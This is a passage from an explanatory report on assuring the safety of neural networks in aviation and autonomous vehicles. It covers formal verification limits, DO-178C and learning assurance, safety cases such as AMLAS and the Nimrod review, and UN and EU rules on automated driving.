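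At a risk of one in a thousand per image, a car that processes ten images a second could rely on a mistaken guarantee about once every 100 seconds. Reducing the risk to one in a billion takes only about 2,060 copies of each image, provided the network gives the same answer for all of them. Computation is the more serious obstacle, because the car would have to run its network about 20,000 times a second. Like the exact proofs, the guarantee also covers only the neighbourhood of one image.

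### Verifying the network and the vehicle together

A network that controls a vehicle affects its own later inputs, because each command moves the vehicle and changes what the sensors measure. A proof about one command therefore does not show that the vehicle stays safe over a whole journey. Closed-loop verification combines the network with a model of the vehicle and follows both over time.

Consider a robot that is d metres from a wall. Once a second, a tiny network with a single ReLU unit sets its speed, in metres per second:

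v = 0.5 × ReLU(d − 5)

After the next second, the distance is d − v. A robot that starts between 15 and 25 metres away is between 10 and 15 metres away after one second and between 7.5 and 10 after two. Each second it halves the part of the distance beyond five metres, so it never gets closer than five metres.

Interval arithmetic cannot show this. It calculates that v lies between 5 and 10, then subtracts the highest speed from the shortest distance, although the robot chooses its highest speed only when it is far away. The new range is 5 to 20 metres instead of 10 to 15. After another second, the range is −2.5 to 20, where a negative distance means that the robot has driven through the wall. Each step starts from the exaggerated range of the step before, so a small loss of precision soon grows until the method warns of a collision that cannot happen.

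Verifiers can avoid this by keeping track of the relation between distance and speed. Another option is to use an invariant, as in the stop-sign proof, where if d is at least 5 now, it will be at least 5 a second later, and therefore forever. For a complicated controller, nobody may be able to guess the invariant, so researchers train a second network to represent it and then verify that network. The cersyve benchmark does this for control tasks with two to six variables. The verifier must check every state within the bounds of the model, instead of small regions around samples. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 statements and refuted the other six.

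These networks have only a few thousand parameters, and the verifier assumes the variables are known. When a system relies on a camera, the lack of a specification for perception becomes a problem again. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* noted in 2019 that methods able to handle large images ignored how a vehicle's classifications follow one another over time, while methods that handled time worked best with few variables.

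*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes how engineers combined partial results for an underwater vehicle that has to follow a pipe or cable using sonar, without GPS and in currents that are not fully predictable. They verified the networks that label the sonar images and, separately, some aspects of the closed loop. They also used simulation to check their model of the vehicle, and during the mission they recalculated the positions it could reach to allow for uncertainty about the surroundings.

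### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format keeps only about seven digits. A computer that calculates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 therefore gets 0, while one that does the subtraction first gets 1. Processors differ in the order in which they add up a unit's inputs, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. A property proved for the exact network might therefore not hold for the network running in the car.

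This affected the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice. In the first scoring, a counterexample had to violate the property on the organisers' own machine. In the second, they allowed an error of one in a million. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs and came first in the first scoring. In the second, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV came last.

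In 2026 the organisers changed the rule to require that a counterexample's input lie exactly within the stated region. A counterexample can now show that another tool's proof is wrong only if its output clearly violates the property on a reference computer. Ladner and colleagues concede that no such rule settles borderline cases for every machine.

How much rounding error matters depends on the property. If a distance estimate may be wrong by up to two metres, an extra millionth of a metre is harmless, but if the network chooses the action with the highest score, a tiny error can change the action when two scores are almost equal. A builder can guard against this by proving the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. Some tools, such as the French verifier PyRAT, allow for rounding in their bounds, at least when they run on an ordinary processor.

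A verifier can also contain programming mistakes, even if its method is sound. The SoundnessBench benchmark tests for such mistakes with 50 false statements, each with a counterexample that is hard to find. In 2025 the tool CORA reported 18 of these statements as proved, and NeuralSAT reported 12. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its team had proposed the benchmark.

Verifiers could remedy this by writing out their proofs, as theorem provers do, so that a small independent program can check them. The competition's organisers call this a longer-term goal. Such checks would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, whose code a language model wrote.

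### Small networks and partial properties

Those who develop and use these tools can reply that many useful networks are small, and that a property can be worth proving even if it does not describe everything the network should do. Engineers at Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark with this in mind. Its networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and estimate from sensor readings how much longer an aircraft part will last. Nobody can write down the correct estimate for every possible set of readings, but the engineers could state some things that should be true of it:

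- Moderate errors in a few readings should change the estimate only slightly.
- When certain readings rise or fall steadily, the estimate should move in the expected direction.
- Given certain ranges of readings, the estimate should lie within an expected range.

In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 62 statements, proving 39 and finding counterexamples to the other 23. A network could satisfy every statement and still be inaccurate, but each counterexample gives engineers a specific fault to investigate before anyone relies on the network. Collins Aerospace expects such checks to help show aviation authorities that a network has no unintended behaviour.

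The tools are also becoming easier to use. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to run the verifier from the 2026 and later versions of MATLAB, the company's widely used software.

Proofs are convincing for a network with a few inputs that have definite meanings, such as distances and speeds. A proof can then cover all the conditions in which the builder intends to use the network, and current tools can often prove or disprove a property in minutes. Proofs are much less convincing for a network that interprets camera images, because most cover only slight variations of selected images.

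## Evidence from the development process

For decades, aviation authorities have approved software mainly on evidence that a team developed it carefully and kept records an inspector can check. Nobody has fully proved this software correct or measured its failure rate.

Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft's hardware will fail by combining the known failure rates of its pumps, valves and circuits. Software has no parts with known failure rates, and no practical test is long enough to confirm aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The authorities therefore leave software faults out of the calculation and expect a disciplined development process instead.

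### Severity levels and objectives

The main standard for this process is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to meet their software rules, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

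The builder begins by asking how badly a failure of the software could affect the aircraft. The answer sets the software's level, from A to E, and the level determines which objectives the builder must meet. For some objectives, the person who checks the work must not be the person who did it. The tables in the standard's Annex A give these totals:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Checked independently | What the tests must exercise in the code |
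|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

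Independence matters because a programmer who misreads a requirement will probably misread it again when testing the code. At level C, the five independent checks all cover whether the team followed its own plans and standards. At level B, someone other than the person who did the work must also check technical matters, such as whether the code matches the design. Level D has far fewer objectives than level C because the builder mostly checks the finished program against its main requirements, without verifying the detailed design or the code.

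### One requirement, from text to test

The reverse-thrust rule from the Warsaw accident, in simplified form, shows how this works:

1. **Requirement.** The team writes "Keep reverse thrust off unless the landing gear on both sides is compressed" and gives it a number, say R17. A reviewer checks that it is clear, testable and consistent with what the aircraft needs.
2. **Design.** Designers add the details a programmer needs, such as how much compression counts, how often the program reads the sensors and what it does if one of them fails. They link each detail to R17.
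3. **Code.** A programmer writes a line that allows reverse thrust if the left gear and the right gear are compressed. A reviewer compares it with the design.
4. **Test.** Testers derive their tests from the requirements instead of the code, so that they do not copy the programmer's mistakes. They also try abnormal inputs, such as a sensor that sends no signal.

The recorded links between these steps provide traceability. An inspector can start from requirement R17 and find the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, or start from a line of code and find the requirement it serves. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* calls this documentation and verification the foundation of aviation software certification.

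The team then measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. A single test with both sides compressed runs every statement in this example. A second test with neither side compressed makes the decision come out the other way, which is enough for level B. But both tests would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and":

| Gear compressed | Result with "and" | Result with "or" |
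|---|---|---|
| Both sides | Allowed | Allowed |
| Neither side | Blocked | Blocked |
| Left only | Blocked | Allowed |
| Right only | Blocked | Allowed |

At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result on its own. Testers therefore have to try one side at a time, which exposes the mistake. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to cover every combination. Ten conditions could need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

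If some code has still not run after all the tests based on requirements, the team has missed a test, left out a requirement or written code that nobody asked for. Coverage is therefore a useful way to look for unintended behaviour. It would not have helped at Warsaw, where the software met its specification. Engineers have to catch a wrong requirement earlier, when they set the requirements for the whole aircraft.

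### From a good process to a good product

Relying on the development process as evidence involves an inference. Faults in software come from human mistakes, and reviews and tests find most of these mistakes. Software that has passed every check should therefore contain few faults, and so should rarely fail.

Careful checking removes faults, but nobody knows how many are left. Suppose a team introduces 1,000 faults, its reviews find 70% of them and its tests find 80% of the rest. Then 60 remain. If the reviewers and testers misunderstand the same requirement, more will remain. DO-178C does not require anyone to measure these percentages, and nobody can tell from the records of completed checks what those checks missed.

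The number of faults remaining in a program is also a poor predictor of how often it will fail. Suppose one program has ten faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million hours. It fails about once in ten million hours. Another program with a single fault that causes a failure once in 100,000 hours fails 100 times as often, and a few thousand hours of testing would probably not reveal that fault.

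DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level B is for software whose failure could be hazardous. Aviation's target for hazardous failures is one per ten million flight hours, and the target for catastrophic failures is 100 times stricter. Yet level A adds only 12 more independent checks and two objectives to level B: the stricter coverage measure and a check on machine code that cannot be traced to the source code. It would be hard to show that these additions make failures 100 times rarer, since measuring either rate would take far too long.

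An authority can still check whether a review was missed, even though it cannot see faults that nobody has found. Development records also help engineers work out what a change will affect and help investigators find where a mistake began. These are good reasons to require a disciplined process, but they do not justify a particular number.

### What aviation's safety record can show

Defenders of the scheme can point to the safety of air travel. According to Hayes and Skogstad (2025) in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, this safety is conventionally attributed to the industry's ethos of compliance and certification, together with redundant designs. They interviewed ten experts on aviation safety and AI.

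Hayes and Skogstad also summarise a different explanation for aviation's reliability, from Downer, who studied the bird-strike tests. In 2017 he attributed it to stable designs and a great many flight hours, and called the industry's strategy "innovative restraint".

Suppose a fault causes a dangerous failure once in ten million hours. No practical test would find it before the aircraft enters service. But in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, the failure would occur about once every three years. Engineers can then correct the fault in the whole fleet, and later models that keep the same design will benefit too. The low failure rate of a mature aircraft is therefore partly a result of its service history, which did not exist when the aircraft was approved.

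This works only if manufacturers keep the design mostly unchanged. One expert told Hayes and Skogstad that a manufacturer may spend five years researching and testing a component, and then does not want to change it unless something goes badly wrong.

It is hard to tell how much each explanation contributes, because modern airliners combine certified software with redundancy, stable designs and long experience. New software in its first years of service would be a better test, because it should be reliable from the start if the process matters most. Littlewood's examples of aircraft whose service records matched earlier claims support this view. The Boeing 737 MAX supports Downer's, because two of the aircraft crashed within two years of the model entering service with new flight-control software. The process probably makes new software good enough to enter service, with experience then making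 it as reliable as the record suggests.

The difference matters for autonomous systems because the builder of a new kind of machine can copy aviation's development process but won't have its record of flight hours. Some of the experts also expect AI to speed up design, and one worried that a new version would arrive before anyone had assessed how the previous one performed in real life.

### Where learning breaks the chain

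One of the worked examples in EASA's guidance is a visual landing system, whose software has to find a runway in a camera image. The builder can still write a requirement for the whole function, such as how accurately it must locate the runway. But no designer breaks this requirement down into details from which a programmer could write the code. Training data take the place of those details, and training produces the weights.

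Links from requirements to code lose most of their value when the software runs a neural network. The program consists of a few lines that multiply, add and apply a simple function, and the same lines could run a network for an unrelated task, such as recognising dogs. What the network does depends on its weights, and a reviewer cannot usefully trace an individual weight to a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting by the committee writing a new standard for SAE International and EUROCAE, describes this low-level design as not directly traceable to functional needs.

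Structural coverage becomes almost useless. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage. The small network from the discussion of proof illustrates this:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

A program might compute each unit in a loop with one decision, "if the total is positive, output it, otherwise output zero". The input (0.8, 0.3) gives totals of 0.5 and −0.5, so a single test covers both outcomes of the decision. Because the decision has only one condition, that test satisfies even the level A measure.

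If training had gone slightly wrong and produced h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁), the test would still give the right answer, 0.5, with full coverage. But with the inputs swapped to (0.3, 0.8), the network would output 0.2 instead of 0.5. Unwanted behaviour in a network uses the same lines of code as everything else, so coverage can't expose it the way it can in ordinary software, where an unwanted function often has its own lines.

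Rare emergencies are another difficulty. A programmer can write a rule for an event that has never happened, but a network needs examples, and most flight data come from normal operations. Networks can memorise individual examples they are given, so one of the experts overstated the problem by claiming that machine learning does not remember special cases because it turns everything into general rules.

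SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compared existing standards with how engineers develop machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that the traditional methods were not enough on their own.

### Objectives for data and training

EASA proposed replacing the missing evidence with "learning assurance". Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency as saying that assurance should shift to the data and the learning process. EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network trained on a sample would perform adequately on data outside that sample.

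The committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, has a similar plan for its standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Engineers usually draw a development process as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The new process looks like a W because it adds a V for preparing the data and for training and checking the model. Engineers then build the model into the aircraft's software and hardware as usual. EASA's guidance uses the same idea, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what a builder must do at each stage to follow it.

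**Data.** The builder must define what the data have to cover and how accurate the labels must be, then check that the data comply. Suppose the landing system makes no errors on 10,000 test images, of which 100 show a wet runway at dusk. By the 3/T rule, its overall error rate is at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. For wet runways at dusk, the upper limit is about 3%, a hundred times higher. A sensible requirement would therefore set a minimum number of images for each important condition, as well as a total.

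The builder records where the training data came from, how it was prepared and which training run produced each version of the model. An investigator can then trace a model back to its data and training run, which may help explain an error. This differs from traceability in DO-178C, because knowing how a weight arose does not reveal its purpose. EASA prefers that builders rely as little as possible on the training software and concentrate on checking the finished model. A builder who claims credit for the training process must qualify the tools used in it.

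**Generalisation.** EASA wants builders to put a number on how well the model will perform on new inputs. If testers draw n examples independently from the conditions of use, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(3/(2n))

To keep the added margin to one percentage point, the builder needs about 15,000 examples that were not used in training. Relying on the training data alone would be much harder, because training chooses a network that fits those data well. The margin would then have to hold for every network that training could have chosen, so if there are N of them, the 3 in the formula becomes 3 + ln N.

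A network with 13,000 parameters, like those in ACAS Xu, has 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings if each parameter has 32 bits. The same one-point margin would then require about 1.4 billion training examples. More refined methods can give tighter limits, but the comparison shows why EASA wants developers to keep separate data for testing. Both calculations also assume that the data resemble what the system will encounter in use.

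**Implementation.** Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller one in the aircraft. The conversion may round a weight of 0.8137 to 0.8125, for example. These small changes can add up, so the builder must show that the converted model still performs as well as the original. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that checking the software and the hardware separately cannot show this.

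DO-178C still applies to the program that runs the model, and a related standard, DO-254, applies to the hardware. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) presents a processor design for neural networks and describes a compiler for which both standards are a key consideration.

These objectives rely on measured performance much more than DO-178C does. The committee describes safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at set thresholds. This gives an authority direct evidence about the product, but that evidence is again subject to the limits of statistical testing. The first edition of the standard will cover systems only up to level C. The committee describes this limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology, and the amount of testing required is another reason for it. At level C, aviation's target for a major failure is one per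 100,000 hours, which a test of 300,000 hours without a failure could support. For level B, the test would have to last 30 million hours.

EASA is equally cautious about severity and initially will not accept learned components at levels A or B. It also classifies systems by how much they leave to people, from those that assist a person, through those that work with one, to advanced automation with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a human "in the loop" needs a workable role, with training and a way to override the system.

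### The FAA's objection

The FAA has told industry that the draft standard concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants builders to write requirements about the model itself and show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the characteristics it has in mind:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
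- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain;
- how large its errors are likely to be in use;
- how much statistical confidence the builder has in its outputs;
- how much a small change in the input alters the output;
- whether the data cover all the valid inputs.

An authority needs evidence about both the development process and the finished model. A builder could follow every step of the process and still produce a poor model, so the authority also needs measurements of how the model performs. But most of these measurements depend on data, and a high score means little if the data leave out conditions the system will face, such as wet runways at dusk. To judge whether they do, the authority has to know how people collected and selected the data.

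The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before setting general rules. In one project, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The company documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA agreed on what evidence would be acceptable and did not relax its standards, even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

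This was a favourable case because the function was at level D and the pilot could ignore its advice. The older algorithm could presumably also supply the right answer for any input, so engineers could check the network against it. No such algorithm exists for finding runways in photographs. The project shows that the FAA can approve a learned component under its existing procedures, but it offers little guidance on perception.

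One of the FAA's principles is to use existing methods unless they are clearly insufficient. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment manufacturers, mainly want the American and European authorities to agree. They warn that companies may otherwise have to certify the same system twice, which could make it too expensive to build.

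### A standard still in draft

EUROCAE has postponed the standard ED-324 more than once. At one point the target was the end of 2025. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports on how to apply it are due in June 2027.

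The delay matters in Europe because EASA is writing rules that builders are expected to meet by following the standard. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. It opened them to three months of public comment and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was still moving toward these more specific requirements. Until the rules are final, builders can use EASA's March 2024 guidance, which the agency says is not definitive, and settle the details of each project with the authority.

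### Why the models are frozen

The first edition of ED-324 covers only models that stop learning before they enter service. The FAA also plans to start with these models, which it calls "learned" systems to distinguish them from "learning" ones. An aircraft can still collect data in flight, but according to Hayes and Skogstad, using that data to change the software requires further development and a new certification.

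Test results apply only to the set of weights that was tested. If 100 aircraft each kept learning from their own flights, they would soon be running 100 different programs, none of them tested. One expert told Hayes and Skogstad that every round of training can create new hazards.

The committee also limits the first edition to supervised learning, in which people supply the right output for each training example. These examples partly replace the detailed requirements, because engineers can check the model's outputs against them. In reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a later edition, a system tries different actions and receives a score for the results, so there may be no list of right actions to check against. EASA (2026) has begun to address reinforcement learning in a proposed third issue of its guidance, which also covers advanced automation.

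Another expert asked whether it makes sense to certify a system in advance if its behaviour is meant to change over time. Freezing the model avoids this problem, but an airline that wanted to retrain its landing system every month would need new evidence each time.

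## Safety cases and the approval of self-driving vehicles

A safety case is a document that joins separate pieces of evidence, such as a proof about a vehicle's brakes, test results for its cameras and records of how a team wrote its software, into one argument. Without that argument, an authority may have all the evidence and still not know whether the vehicle is safe enough to use. The document states a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. DO-178C gives builders a list of objectives to meet, but builders who write a safety case must also explain why their evidence is sufficient.

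Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The nuclear and rail industries also use them, and developers of general-purpose AI have begun to write their own.

### A safety case for a shuttle

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a fixed route through hospital grounds, in daylight, at up to 18 km/h. The shuttle reacts in half a second and brakes at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 7.5 metres to stop. The company adds a 1.5-metre margin, so the sensors must detect a person at least 9 metres ahead.

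The top claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route in these conditions. Say the company and the hospital define "acceptably safe" to mean that when a person is in the path at least nine metres ahead, the shuttle fails to stop in time at most once in 10,000 encounters. Four sub-claims support this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Braking:** if the sensors report a person at least nine metres ahead, the shuttle stops in time | Proof of the stopping distance; brake tests with a full load on wet and dry ground | The brakes and tyres stay as good as they were in the tests |
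| **Sensing:** the sensors miss at most one person in 10,000 | 30,000 encounters recorded in a business park, without a miss | People at the hospital resemble people in the business park |
| **Build:** the shuttle in service runs the software that engineers proved and tested | Traceability links, reviews and version records | The records are accurate |
| **Limits:** the shuttle runs only on its route, in daylight, at up to 18 km/h | Tests of the speed limiter, the position check and the light sensor | Satellite positioning works between the hospital's buildings |

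The proof assumes a braking figure that comes from the brake tests. The proof and the tests apply to the shuttle in service only if it runs the same software, and the development records provide the evidence for that. The builder also has to justify inferring the top claim from the four sub-claims. That inference would fail if the sub-claims left out a serious hazard, such as a door that traps someone's arm, so a full case would need more rows.

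Suppose a reviewer notices that only 300 of the 30,000 people recorded in the business park used wheelchairs. The system missed none of the 300, so the 3/T rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate for wheelchair users, with 95% confidence. If one person in ten on the hospital route uses a wheelchair, missed wheelchair users alone could bring the overall miss rate to one in 1,000, ten times the rate the company claimed.

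Specialists call such an objection a defeater. The company can no longer rely on the sensing claim, so the top claim loses its support too, even though the objection doesn't show that the shuttle misses wheelchair users. The company could record another 30,000 encounters on the hospital route, with an operator aboard to brake if necessary. If the sensors missed nobody, this would restore the claim for the average person. But only about 3,000 of these encounters would involve wheelchair users, so the limit on the miss rate for them would still be one in 1,000. The hospital would have to decide whether evidence about the average person is enough.

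Another remedy is to add a laser scanner that stops the shuttle for any solid object taller than 20 centimetres. Engineers can specify and test this behaviour without defining a wheelchair, though the shuttle will also stop for suitcases. Adding the scanner changes the machine as well as the document, and it's much cheaper before the company has bought a fleet.

### What the case must cover when a component is learned

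UL, an American safety organisation, published the standard UL 4600 in 2020 for products that operate without a human driver. It requires the builder to write a safety case, and it lists topics the case must address and mistakes builders should avoid. Someone independent of the development team must then assess the case. The standard does not set a pass mark or prescribe any technology.

In the safety case for a learned component, the builder has to argue that the training and test data adequately cover the operating conditions and that the labels are accurate. The builder must also explain how the component handles variations in its inputs and why later retraining will not make it dangerous.

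UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true once the vehicle is in use. For the shuttle, the company could count how often the laser scanner stops the shuttle for a person the camera's neural network missed. If this happens more than once in 10,000 encounters, the network is worse than its builders assumed, even if nobody has been hurt.

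A method from the University of York, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), gives more detailed instructions for the learned part. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021. Its six stages each produce evidence and a piece of the argument. For the shuttle's camera network they might look like this:

1. **Scope.** Engineers work out what the shuttle's safety requires of the network, such as detecting people at least nine metres away.
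2. **Requirements.** They turn this into performance the network can achieve on images, and state the variations it must tolerate, such as low sun or rain on the lens.
3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain, and check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They keep separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Training.** They record why they chose this kind of network and these settings, and test the result internally.
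5. **Verification.** They check the requirements using data that had no part in development, and add formal proofs where the tools allow it.
6. **Deployment.** They install the network in the shuttle and test it with the real cameras and computer. They also plan what the shuttle should do when the network is wrong.

The wheelchair problem should become apparent at the third stage, when someone compares the people in the data with the people on the route. But engineers cannot use AMLAS to work out how many images of wheelchair users would be enough, and it would not help if nobody thought of wheelchairs. The method makes these judgements visible, so a reviewer can dispute them.

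### Arguing for a decision already made

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier.

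Haddon-Cave found this safety case was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Because the Nimrod had flown for 30 years, most of the people involved assumed it was safe and treated the case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave thought a careful analysis would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

Nancy Leveson regards this as a general weakness. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful evidence favourably, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Safety engineers traditionally start from an accident and look for ways it could happen. An engineer who has to support the shuttle's sensing claim might stop at 30,000 encounters without a miss,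 while one who has to explain how the shuttle could run over a patient would probably soon think of wheelchairs.

The Nimrod is an extreme example, since the RAF had been flying it for decades and was very unlikely to ground it because of a document that everyone expected to be reassuring. A team that writes its safety case while designing a machine can still change the machine. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed making them shorter and calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would concentrate on what could go wrong.

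One common remedy is to make a safety case's authors state and answer the best objections to each claim. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) gives some experimental support for this. Students with firm views on the death penalty judged studies for and against its deterrent effect. Those told to be objective still favoured the study that agreed with them. Telling students to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite was much more effective. Engineers working to a deadline are in a very different situation, but the result suggests that authors need a specific task, not just a reminder to be fair.

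The other remedy is independent review, which the Nimrod's safety case also had. The Ministry employed the defence company QinetiQ as an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had endorsed the work without examining it properly. Reviewers can find faults when they look for them. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, collected examples of bad reasoning from real safety arguments, but this is weak evidence that review prevents accidents. Leveson complained in 2011 that most writing about safety cases was opinion or advice on how to prepare them, with little data on whether they work. Stated objections and independent reviewers are worth having because they cost little compared with an accident, but an authority should not treat either as proof that a case is sound.

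### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules that make a safety case central to approving self-driving vehicles. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 treaty. Countries that apply it use type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation that countries such as the United States, under a separate treaty, can write into their own law.

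The rules cover systems at level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). At level 3, a car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. The manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is close to the standard Britain has proposed.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations, lists what a manufacturer must do:

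- run a safety management system, meaning an organised way of finding and controlling risks from design to the end of the vehicle's life;
- write a safety case showing that the vehicle can perform the whole driving task safely;
- test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads;
- monitor vehicles after sale and report on their safety.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the authority audits the safety management system, among other tasks, and the vehicle must store data about its driving. The audit gives the authority some reason to trust evidence it can't reproduce. A small agency can repeat a braking test but not millions of simulated miles, so it needs to know how the manufacturer chose the scenarios and checked the simulator.

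According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits vehicles that operate in very different conditions, because a fixed set of tests for a motorway lorry would reveal little about the hospital shuttle. Manufacturers could also train their systems to pass a test they knew in advance.

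The disadvantage is that authorities may apply the same words differently. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a draft under which manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and no approach is preferred. One company might compare crash rates with those of human drivers and another might compare reaction times in chosen scenarios, so a car could meet one standard and fail the other.

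Other countries may rely on the judgement of the authority that first approves a vehicle. In January, Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities also apply to those that receive an approval from abroad. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. However, an approval does not automatically allow the vehicle to operate everywhere, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Detailed guidance should make authorities more consistent, but it was still in draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) set out a plan to submit it in September.

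The UN Regulation is not yet in force, although news reports described it as adopted. electrive expected it to take effect around mid-August. Under the official notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the treaty's members have six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than a fifth object, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. Any member may still decline to apply it. China said in January that it was preparing a national regulation based on the draft global rules, with more detailed provisions.

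### European approval and the unfinished experiment

Since 2022, the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 has covered fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles on a set route and cars that park themselves. The European Commission reasoned that these systems are too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone, so the manufacturer must also document that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. In Germany, the approval authority requires a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system before it grants approval (KBA, *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*).

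A manufacturer using the EU's scheme for small production runs may register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) says the technology now justifies lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking, and sets extra requirements for those systems. A car must not exceed 30 km/h while parking itself and must avoid hitting anyone crossing or standing in its path. Testers place an object in front of the car in awkward positions, such as around a curve or just below a ramp.

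The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the manufacturer says the system can detect. A car might therefore pass every test with a dummy the size of a five-year-old and still fail to detect a crawling baby. The authority can prevent this because it sets the pass criteria and can demand additional scenarios, but someone there has to think of crawling babies, just as the reviewer of the shuttle had to think of wheelchairs.

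In *A Laboratory on the Road* (November 2026), Eriksson argues that the 2022 regulation never resolves the uncertainty about how these vehicles will behave. He starts from Jenna Burrell's earlier account of why outsiders can't see how algorithms work: companies keep secrets, most people lack the technical knowledge, and machine learning is hard even for experts to interpret. Eriksson adds that some behaviour emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment, so inspecting the software could not reveal it.

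According to Eriksson, European regulators responded in three ways. They limited the vehicles to an operational design domain, tested the behaviour of the whole system in scenarios instead of examining how each part works, and moved more of the testing onto public roads and into the period after approval. The last change removes the boundary between testing a vehicle and using it. He concludes that the public have become subjects in an experiment that continues indefinitely, while regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology.

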